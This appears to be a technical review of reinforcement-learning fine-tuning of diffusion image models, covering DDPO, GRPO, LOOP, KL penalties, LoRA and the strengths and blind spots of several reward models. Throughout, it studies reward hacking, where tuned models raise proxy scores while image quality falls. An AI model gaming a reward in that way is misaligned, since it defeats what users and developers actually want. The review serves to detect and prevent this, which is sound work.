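# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of diffusion models: generalisation, composability and reward hacking

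## What it means to fine-tune a diffusion model with reinforcement learning

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through a series of denoising steps. In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, a user types a prompt, the program generates a grid of random numbers, and a neural network removes a little of the noise at each step until an image remains. The network learns to do this during pre-training on a large collection of captioned images, and the pre-trained network is called the base model.

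Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning trains the base model further without a new image dataset. The model generates images for a list of prompts, a reward function scores each image, and an algorithm changes the network's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gave the method a form that later work still uses.

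### From noise to a picture

Pre-training starts from finished images and spoils them. The developer takes an image $x_0$ and blends it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ (random numbers from a bell curve) by an amount that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the final step $T$, where almost none of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption $c$, and is trained to reduce the squared error of its estimate of the noise $\epsilon$.

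Generation begins at the other end. The program draws pure noise $x_T$, the network estimates the noise in it, and a fixed formula removes part of that estimate. Most popular samplers then add a small dose of fresh noise, so that each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution around a mean $\mu_\theta$ that the network supplies:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

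The sampler is the rule for getting from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. It is separate from the network's weights, so the same network can run with fifty steps or ten, and with or without fresh noise.

Stable Diffusion denoises images in a latent space, the compressed code of a separately trained autoencoder. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper it is based on, moved the process there because training a powerful model on pixels often took hundreds of GPU days. As *A-STAR* (2023) describes, the system encodes the prompt, draws a random latent, runs the denoising steps and decodes the final latent into an image. The text encoder turns the prompt's words into vectors, and through cross-attention each region of the developing image draws on the vectors relevant to it, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains.

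One more ingredient is nearly universal. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed training the network both with captions and without them, so that it can make two noise estimates at every step, and then mixing the two with a guidance weight $w$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

At $w=1$ the mixture is just the prompted estimate. At $w=5$ it is five times the prompted estimate minus four times the captionless one, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. As $w$ increases, images for the same prompt improve in quality but become more alike.

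Guidance also complicates fine-tuning. When Black and colleagues updated only the prompted estimate, performance fell quickly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight miscalibrated, which produced worse samples for the next round to train on. They fixed the weight at 5 and trained the guided mixture of prompted and unprompted estimates instead, so the model learned to score well at that one guidance setting.

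### Flow matching

Many recent image generators use flow matching, which *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) classes as a specific kind of diffusion model. The blend of image and noise is now a straight line,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Between one image and one noise sample the velocity is constant, $x_1 - x_0$, and the network learns to predict it. Many such lines pass through any given $x_t$. The best prediction is therefore an average over all the velocities compatible with that point, as *Pooling Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) explains. To make an image, the program starts from noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity.

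A flow-matching model's steps are deterministic, so the starting noise fixes the final image. Reinforcement learning, however, needs to try variations and compare the results. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise at every step and corrects the velocity to compensate, which in theory leaves the distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. With this change, a flow-matching model also takes Gaussian steps, so the account below applies to both families. We use "diffusion model" for both unless the difference matters.

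Four base models recur in the experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a small, old and widely used latent diffusion model, and SDXL is its higher-resolution successor. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 Dev are flow-matching models. The scores below come from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains what the prompt describes. Liu and colleagues assembled the scores partly from other papers.

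| Base model | Type | GenEval overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | diffusion | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| SDXL | diffusion | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | flow matching | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | flow matching | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Some experiments may start from a "base" model that has already had one round of alignment with human preferences. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 tuned their large models on pairs of preferred and rejected images.

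### Why add a reward

The table shows the practical reason for fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gets the number of objects right about half the time and their relative position right about a quarter of the time. Pre-training trains the model to produce images that resemble its training data, and an image of three giraffes can do that even when the prompt asked for four. Black and colleagues note that changing the training objective to follow likelihood more strictly often makes images look worse.

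Some goals are hard to specify in a prompt. Captions rarely mention file size, for example, so no wording will reliably produce an image that compresses to a small file. But a program can measure file size quickly, and Black and colleagues therefore used it as a reward.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contrasts reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the pre-training loss and changes the data, for example by adding better pictures, while reinforcement learning makes the reward itself the objective. This means that someone who can score pictures can train the model without having a collection of good ones.

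Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning can produce large gains. Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval scores from 0.50 to 0.95 on counting and from 0.24 to 0.99 on position. In a separate run, they raised its accuracy at rendering legible text from 59% to 92%. Both runs were scored on the quantity that training optimised. For GenEval, the benchmark's scripts generated the training prompts, and its detection pipeline both supplied the reward and marked the test, although the test prompts were kept out of training. The results show that the optimisation works, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether the pictures improved in other respects.

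### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Applying it to a diffusion model requires defining the actions. The simplest choice is to treat the whole image as a single action. However, the algorithm then requires the probability that the model would produce that image, which can't be computed exactly because it depends on every possible denoising path to the image.

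Black and colleagues instead treated each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, $(c, t, x_t)$. The action is the next, less noisy image, $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the diffusion model, written as the Gaussian $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ given earlier. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished image. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian with known mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, so its log-probability is, up to a constant, $-\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$.

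For the training prompt "four wolves in the park", the text encoder first turns the phrase into vectors. The weights of the text encoder and the autoencoder stay frozen throughout. The program then draws a random latent, $x_{50}$, to start a run of fifty steps. The network estimates the noise with and without the prompt, and guidance mixes the two estimates. The sampler computes the mean for the next latent and adds fresh noise to get $x_{49}$, which is the first action. The program stores this action with its log-probability. Forty-nine more actions follow in the same way, none with any reward.

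Then the decoder turns $x_0$ into a picture, and the reward is computed for the first time. The reward function in this experiment was ImageReward, a model of human preferences about images and their prompts. Suppose the picture has only three wolves and scores below average for this prompt. The advantage is the score minus that average, divided by how much scores for the prompt normally vary. Because it is negative here, the update makes all fifty stored steps less probable; a positive advantage would make them more probable.

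The algorithm receives only one score for all fifty denoising steps, so it cannot tell from a single image which step left out the fourth wolf. It can learn which steps help only by averaging over many images, 256 per round in Black and colleagues' set-up. It also has no information about what a wolf is, beyond what raises the score.

### KL divergence and LoRA

An objective that consists of reward alone places no value on anything the reward function leaves out. The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the base model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures the distance:

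$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence compares the probability of each image under the tuned model with its probability under the reference. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, averaged over images drawn from the tuned model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the tuned model produces more images that the reference would rarely produce. Training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence.

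Uehara and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the ideal tuned model multiplies each image's reference probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one image scores a point higher than another, tuning multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. An image with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

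The divergence is asymmetric, and it can be small even when the tuned model loses much of the reference's diversity. If the tuned model produced only one tenth of the reference's outputs, measured by probability, and kept their relative proportions, the divergence would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A sufficiently strong reward would outweigh that penalty. In practice, training code sums the divergence over denoising steps instead of computing it over whole images. At each step, the divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

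Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits how many numbers training may adjust. The developer freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 16 adjusts 32,000. This saves memory and lets the developer store the change separately from the model as a small set of weights. Black and colleagues used LoRA for the wolf experiment and needed a learning rate thirty times their usual one to get results comparable to full fine-tuning. LoRA does not by itself limit how far the images drift, which is the purpose of the KL penalty.

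### Three reported difficulties

Lee and Ye (2025) open *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment* by saying that fine-tuning diffusion models with reinforcement learning often struggles with generalisation, composability and robustness against reward hacking. The abstract of the CVPR 2026 version, *PromptLoop*, contains the same sentence.

Lee and Ye use the three difficulties to motivate a rival method, which leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains a language model to rewrite the prompt during denoising. In support they cite only one work, by Kim and colleagues, on aligning diffusion models at sampling time, which is also an alternative to changing the weights. The complaint may still be true, but it is a motivating claim in an introduction, and each part of it needs to be tested.

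Lee and Ye use generalisation to mean transfer across models, and write that improvements "often fail to generalize across models". By that definition, weight tuning starts at a disadvantage, because weights trained for Stable Diffusion 1.5 do not fit into SDXL, while any text-to-image model can take a rewritten prompt. A fairer test also covers new prompts and new sampling settings, and measures how much of the gain over the base model under training conditions remains under the new ones. The results can differ depending on what is changed. Black and colleagues found that a model tuned for aesthetic quality on 45 animals kept its gain very well on other animals and less well on household objects, which is compatible with a complete failure to transfer to another model.

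A fine-tuning method is composable if its gain survives when it is combined with another alignment method. Testing this requires scoring four setups: the base model, the tuned model, the base model with the other method, and the tuned model with the other method. Suppose tuning alone adds 0.3 to the base model's score and the other method alone adds 0.2. A joint gain of 0.5 means the two gains add up, 0.3 means the other method contributed nothing on top of tuning, and anything below 0.2 means the two interfere badly.

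Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward, a computable score used as a substitute for what people want, rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. If quality merely stays flat, that is not reward hacking. Detecting it requires human judges or a held-out metric, which is a score not used in training. The wolf prompt is a mild example. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and checked the images with a separate aesthetic score, which began to drop for that prompt within 25,000 reward evaluations.

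## Choosing the reward and knowing what it misses

ImageReward, which scored the wolves, is one of several common kinds of reward function. Before training on any of them, it helps to know how it computes the score and which changes to a picture would leave the score the same.

### File size and aesthetic score

File size is the simplest case. Black and colleagues fixed every image at 512 by 512 pixels, compressed it as a JPEG, and rewarded small files in one experiment and large files in another. The measurement is exact and needs no training data. When rewarded for small files, the model removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained, and the reward did not measure how much this damaged the images. When rewarded for large files, it added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses badly.

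The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find an image. It uses CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. A linear model, fitted to 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, predicts a rating from CLIP's image vector. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork. Consistent with this, the model that Black and colleagues fine-tuned on this reward shifted from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings.

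*ReNO* (2024), a paper on optimising the starting noise, points out that the predictor never receives the prompt. A good drawing of a horse therefore gets the same score whether the user asked for a horse or a bus.

### Preference models

A preference model learns from choices between images. People look at two images for the same prompt and pick one, and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that they pick the first:

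$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the score $r$ until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. An image that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding ten to every score for one prompt would not change the probabilities. This means raw scores can't safely be compared across prompts. The advantage avoids this problem by subtracting the average score for the prompt.

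*ImageReward* (2023) collected 136,892 pairwise image comparisons for 8,878 real user prompts. Annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images. The ImageReward model builds on BLIP, an encoder for images and text, while HPSv2 (Human Preference Score) and PickScore fine-tune CLIP (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*).

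Recent preference models use far more data. Arena runs a public leaderboard where users vote between images from two unnamed models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about five million of these votes and used versions of it, together with other rewards, to tune the image generator FLUX.2 dev. When the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, the tuned generator beat the untuned one in 53.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The figure rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with the full set.

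Two images for one prompt usually differ in polish, style and correctness at once, so a model can often predict the winner from polish alone, and collecting more votes does not fix this. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, removed this shortcut by keeping the image fixed and changing the text. The reward model had to score a correct caption above an incorrect one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with accuracy at predicting human preferences in the first column.

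| Model | Human preference | Added object or attribute | Position (WhatsUp test) | Counting (CVBench test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 96.1 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 81.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 91.9 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The three older models score close to chance on position, so PickScore is unlikely to help a developer who wants the cup to the left of the plate. All three are much better at detecting when a caption mentions something absent from the picture, and HPSv2 reached 79.9% on CountBench, another counting test.

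The bottom two rows are more surprising. HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, fine-tuned on more than a million preference pairs. Fine-tuning improved its accuracy at predicting preferences by ten points but lowered its scores by eleven points on position and eighteen on added objects. Su and colleagues reduced these losses in their own reward model by mixing in pairs that share an image but have different captions, which made up about a quarter of the training data. Their model predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, about as well as HPSv3. Human annotators also disagree with each other, and Su and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as 73%.

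Su and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored higher on GenEval throughout training with their reward than with the others, reaching 61.5%. Liu and colleagues report 63% for the same model before any tuning, so the two set-ups must differ, and Su and colleagues' scores are informative only for comparing the rewards with each other.

Other work builds the reward model from an image generator. *DiT-Reward* (2026) argues that a network able to draw a scene must already represent quality, composition and fit with the prompt. Its reward model scores the latent, which can avoid decoding the image. Changing the architecture doesn't remove bias, though. The latent reward model in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tended to score images with people higher, and the generator trained on it sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned.

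### Object detectors and text recognition

Some requirements have a right answer that a program can check. *GenEval* (Ghosh, 2023) uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object it recognises. A script counts the boxes and compares their positions, and another vision model checks colours. The benchmark has 553 prompts in six categories, which *RAISE* (2026) lists as single object, two objects, counting, colours, position and attribute binding (putting the right colour on the right object).

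Liu and colleagues turned the counting check into a graded reward for training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Here $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the number of objects the prompt asks for and $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. If the prompt asks for five apples and the image has four, the reward is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$. Six apples also score 0.8, and ten score 0. For prompts about colour or position, a correct count earns part of the reward and a correct colour or position earns the rest.

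Their reward for legible text compares the words in the image with the words in the prompt:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

$N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is now the number of characters requested, and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the text. A sign that reads "BREAK" instead of "BREAD" needs one substitution in five letters, so it also scores 0.8.

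Neither score depends on the quality of the rest of the image. Four apples on a smeared grey background score 0.8 if the detector still recognises them. When Liu and colleagues trained on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty, accuracy reached 0.95, but DeQA, a learned score of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. Training on the text reward without a penalty lowered DeQA to 3.66. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also shows that training on a text reward can produce noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds.

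A checkable reward is also only as reliable as its checker. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling generation without retraining, includes an audit of 227 of its images that GenEval's evaluator had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only images marked as failures, so it doesn't estimate how many bad images pass, and GPT-5.5 also makes mistakes. Still, wrongly failing an image during training would penalise the model for drawing what the prompt requested.

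### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so it can check things for which no detector exists. To serve as a reward, the answer must be converted into a number, and there are several ways to do that.

Black and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early model of this type, what was happening in the picture. They then used BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to score how closely its description matched the prompt. A detail in the picture could raise the reward only if it affected LLaVA's description. Nearly all the images became more cartoon-like or artistic during training, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that most pre-training images of animals playing chess were cartoons. They did not test which explanation is right.

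Reading off the model's confidence in a one-word answer is more direct:

$$r(x,c) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x,\ \text{"Is this a good image of: } c\text{?"})$$

Su and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way in the table above. It was the strongest of the five on content but the weakest at predicting which image people would like, at 56.6%.

Ban and colleagues used a checklist that a language model wrote in advance, splitting each of 10,000 prompts into about 18 yes/no questions. No human annotator audited the questions. A vision-language model answered them for every image, and the reward is the fraction of applicable questions answered "yes", so 17 out of 18 gives 0.94. Anything the checklist omits can get worse without lowering the reward. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) addresses the choice of questions. According to Ban and colleagues, it selects and weights its rules by fitting them to human preference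 data.

Judges can also score content and quality together. *DynEval* (2026) does this with a model trained on 250,000 samples without human annotations. In the paper's examples, the model's scores are close to human ratings where GenEval and other evaluators score incorrectly, but the examples were chosen to illustrate those failures.

### A test with flawed images

Most of these tests check whether the right things are in the picture. Hong and colleagues tested whether reward models penalise things that could not exist, such as a tennis racket with impossible geometry or a person with duplicated limbs. They assembled 202 pairs of generated images, each pair sharing a prompt, in which people had judged one image clean and the other flawed.

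Each pair counted as 1 if the reward model scored the clean image higher, 0.5 if the scores tied and 0 if it scored the flawed image higher. Accuracy is the average over all pairs, so random scoring would give about 0.5. UnifiedReward in the table is a vision-language model fine-tuned to output scores, and Grounding DINO is an object detector.

| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
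|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |

For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored the clean image 0.2795 and the flawed one 0.2988, while the detector scored both a perfect 1.0.

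With 202 pairs, chance can move an accuracy by about 0.07 in either direction. HPS and DeQA are therefore indistinguishable from random guessing on this test, and the aesthetic predictor tends to score the flawed images higher. If a reward's accuracy is near 0.5, training on it would create almost no net pressure for or against flaws of this kind, so they can become more common whenever they accompany something that raises the reward.

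Counting a tie as half a success hides some differences between reward models. UnifiedReward and ImageReward have nearly the same accuracy, but UnifiedReward gave equal scores to 92 pairs. When it scored the two images differently, it was right in 86 of 110 cases, or 78%, compared with 68% for ImageReward. In training, UnifiedReward would often give no signal about a flaw, but the signals it did give would be more reliable.

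The table also matters for interpreting checks for reward hacking. Liu and colleagues used four held-out metrics for image quality and preference: Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. A large fall in DeQA is still worth taking seriously, but a steady DeQA or aesthetic score is poor evidence that training hasn't damaged how the model draws hands and tennis rackets.

### Training on one reward at a time

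Hong and colleagues also trained an image generator on each of several rewards to see how the other scores changed. They used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model, which produces an image as a sequence of discrete codes, much as a language model produces words. They ran about 3,000 training steps with HPS alone, Grounding DINO alone, HPS plus Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

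Training on each reward mainly raised scores on metrics in the same family. Training on HPS increased HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered object and prompt-match scores, and the images became vivid and over-saturated. The metrics began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Training on the detector or on ORM improved its own score but lowered the aesthetic, preference and DeQA scores, and produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, though the colours stayed unnatural. Hong and colleagues found distorted and duplicated objects under all these rewards, so they argue for adding a separate penalty for artifacts.

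The single rewards do better in their benchmark results than this account suggests. They tested Janus-Pro with 1 billion and with 7 billion parameters on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o judges consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Training reward | 1B consistency | 1B realism | 1B aesthetic | 7B consistency | 7B realism | 7B aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
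| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The small model improved on all three measures whichever reward it received. In the large model, HPS raised aesthetic quality but lowered realism and, slightly, consistency, which fits the definition of reward hacking much better than the small model's results do. A plausible explanation is that a weak generator has so much room for improvement that even a narrow reward helps, and that the trade-offs appear once the easy gains are gone. Two model sizes and one judge are not enough to establish this. Using both rewards together raised every measure at both sizes, so the case for combining them does not depend on that explanation.

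The test on 202 pairs concerns finished images and the models that score them, so it applies directly to diffusion models if these make similar mistakes. The training runs are weaker evidence because diffusion training adjusts denoising steps and starts from different weights. There is no reason to expect a collapse at the same training step or changes of the same size.

Image quality, as measured by DeQA, also fell in Liu and colleagues' unpenalised runs with checkable rewards. The pattern is less clear with a preference model. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without a penalty, DeQA rose slightly, from 4.07 to 4.16, and the aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 6.15, but the model lost diversity, and different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues suspect that their quality metrics overlap with PickScore, which would make these scores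 weaker evidence that quality held up.

### Which reward to use

A checkable reward is the natural choice when the goal has a right answer, such as the number of objects or the wording of a sign. It needs no annotators, and a person can see why an image scored 0.8. It also covers position and counting, which the older preference models judge badly. The developer has to find another way to keep the rest of the image from degrading, and should inspect a sample of the checker's failures before training on them.

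Preference models are better suited to open requests, because no count or edit distance measures whether a country road looks convincingly Impressionist. But He and colleagues note that such models are accurate only within the distribution of their training data, and optimisation can quickly push the images outside it.

For a general-purpose image generator, the best evidence favours a mixture of rewards. Ban and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions of FLUX.2 dev with the untuned model. Training on the Arena preference model alone gave a win rate of 50.7%, which is no real improvement, and training on the checklist alone gave 36.6%. Training on both gave 58.9%. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, the same three runs scored 41.7%, 36.7% and 55.7%. Each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints in a single training run, selected on the same prompts that produced the score, so the values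 are probably too high.

Mixing rewards does not guarantee improvement either. Another generator, Ideogram 4, won only 40.1% of comparisons when tuned with the same pair of rewards, plus a text reward used in every run. Adding a checklist that penalised unrequested additions where the prompt called for strict adherence raised this to 55.3%. With that checklist included, tuning raised FLUX.2 dev from 1,133 to 1,190 points in blind votes by Arena's users, equivalent to winning about 58% of direct comparisons with the untuned version. The training prompts also came from Arena's users, so the model was tested on familiar kinds of prompts, but human votes are a much better check than another reward model.

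Each score added to the mixture leaves one fewer for checking the result, so the developer should decide before training which metric to hold out. If structural flaws are the main worry, Hong and colleagues' pairs support holding out ImageReward or UnifiedReward rather than DeQA or the aesthetic predictor.

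## Choosing the update that trains the model

An update rule turns the scores for a batch of images into changes to the network's weights. Early rules treated fine-tuning as ordinary training on a better dataset. Later rules make fuller use of each score and differ in how much memory and computing time they need.

### Reward-weighted regression

The simplest rule keeps the pre-training loss. The model generates images, the reward function scores them, and the network trains on its own images with more weight on the better ones:

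$$w(x_0,c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{\lambda r(x_0,c)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for image $x_0$ and prompt $c$, $\lambda$ sets how steeply an image's weight rises with its reward, and $Z$ rescales the weights to sum to one. Black and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, so one extra point of reward raised an image's weight by 22%. They also tried a cruder version that discarded the lowest-reward 90% of the images and weighted the rest equally.

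Reward-weighted regression has roughly the same target as the KL-penalised objective, but the theory behind it requires the log-probability of the finished image, and the denoising loss provides only a bound on that. The weights are also never negative, so the network is still trained to reproduce images with very low rewards, though only weakly.

In Black and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, reward-weighted regression gained less reward per image scored than their own algorithm, on both file size and aesthetic score. It trained on 10,000 images per round, while their algorithm used 256, so stale data might have explained the gap. But generating new images more often improved the results only up to a point and then made them worse, and reward-weighted regression never matched their algorithm.

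### DDPO

The rival was denoising diffusion policy optimisation, or DDPO. It works with the probability of the whole denoising path instead of the finished image:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

A program can compute each of these Gaussian factors exactly, unlike the probability of the finished image. DDPO does not need that probability, because the average reward over paths equals the average reward over images.

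To raise the average reward, DDPO estimates its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ raises it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The product becomes a sum because the log of a product is a sum of logs, and the term for the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. This is the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE. The reward enters only as a number, so any function that returns a number can serve as the reward, including one that measures file size.

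For a Gaussian step, each term in the sum has a simple meaning:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}\,(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta)^{\top}(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)$$

The difference $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is the noise the sampler added at that step. The update should move the predicted mean $\mu_\theta$ towards $x_{t-1}$ if the image scored well and away from it if the image scored badly, so in practice the advantage replaces $r$. Subtracting the prompt's average reward from $r$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually makes the estimate less noisy. Black and colleagues estimated that average with a running mean for each prompt.

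The score-function estimator is only valid for images that the current weights produced. After one update the weights have changed, so the whole batch of 256 images is spent. DDPO's second version reuses the batch by correcting for the change with a ratio, a technique called importance sampling:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The denominator is the step's probability under the weights that generated the image. Black and colleagues split each batch into four parts and made four updates. The correction becomes unreliable if the new weights move far from the old ones, so they limited it with clipping, taken from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For a step with advantage $A$, training maximises

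$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function cuts off values outside the given range. With a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once the ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, so that step no longer pushes the weights. With a negative advantage, it goes flat below $1-\varepsilon$. Black and colleagues needed an unusually small $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001. Clipping limits each round of updates, but it doesn't stop the model from drifting a long way over many rounds.

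The importance-sampling version slightly outperformed the score-function version, probably because it made more updates from the same images.

DPOK, which Fan and colleagues developed at the same time, also uses a policy gradient but adds a KL penalty. Fan and colleagues mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Black and colleagues trained one model on four of those prompts without a KL penalty, and it beat DPOK's published scores on all four after 20,000 reward evaluations. The two teams used different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

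### Comparing images for the same prompt

A running average can lag behind a model that is improving quickly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024, draws a group of $G$ images for one prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for five apples, and four images contain one, two, three and four apples. Under the counting reward described earlier, the images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224.

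| Apples in the image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

All four images are wrong, but the update still makes the path to four apples more likely and the path to one apple less likely. If every image had scored 0.2, all the differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. If the scores differed only slightly, dividing by a tiny standard deviation would magnify differences that might be noise.

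Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Their algorithm, leave-one-out PPO (LOOP), draws $K$ images per prompt and compares each reward with the average of the others. In the apple example the advantages are −0.40, −0.13, 0.13 and 0.40, which are the differences from the group mean multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, here 4/3. When $K$ is fixed, the leave-one-out average therefore changes only the size of the update, and the main difference from GRPO is the omitted division.

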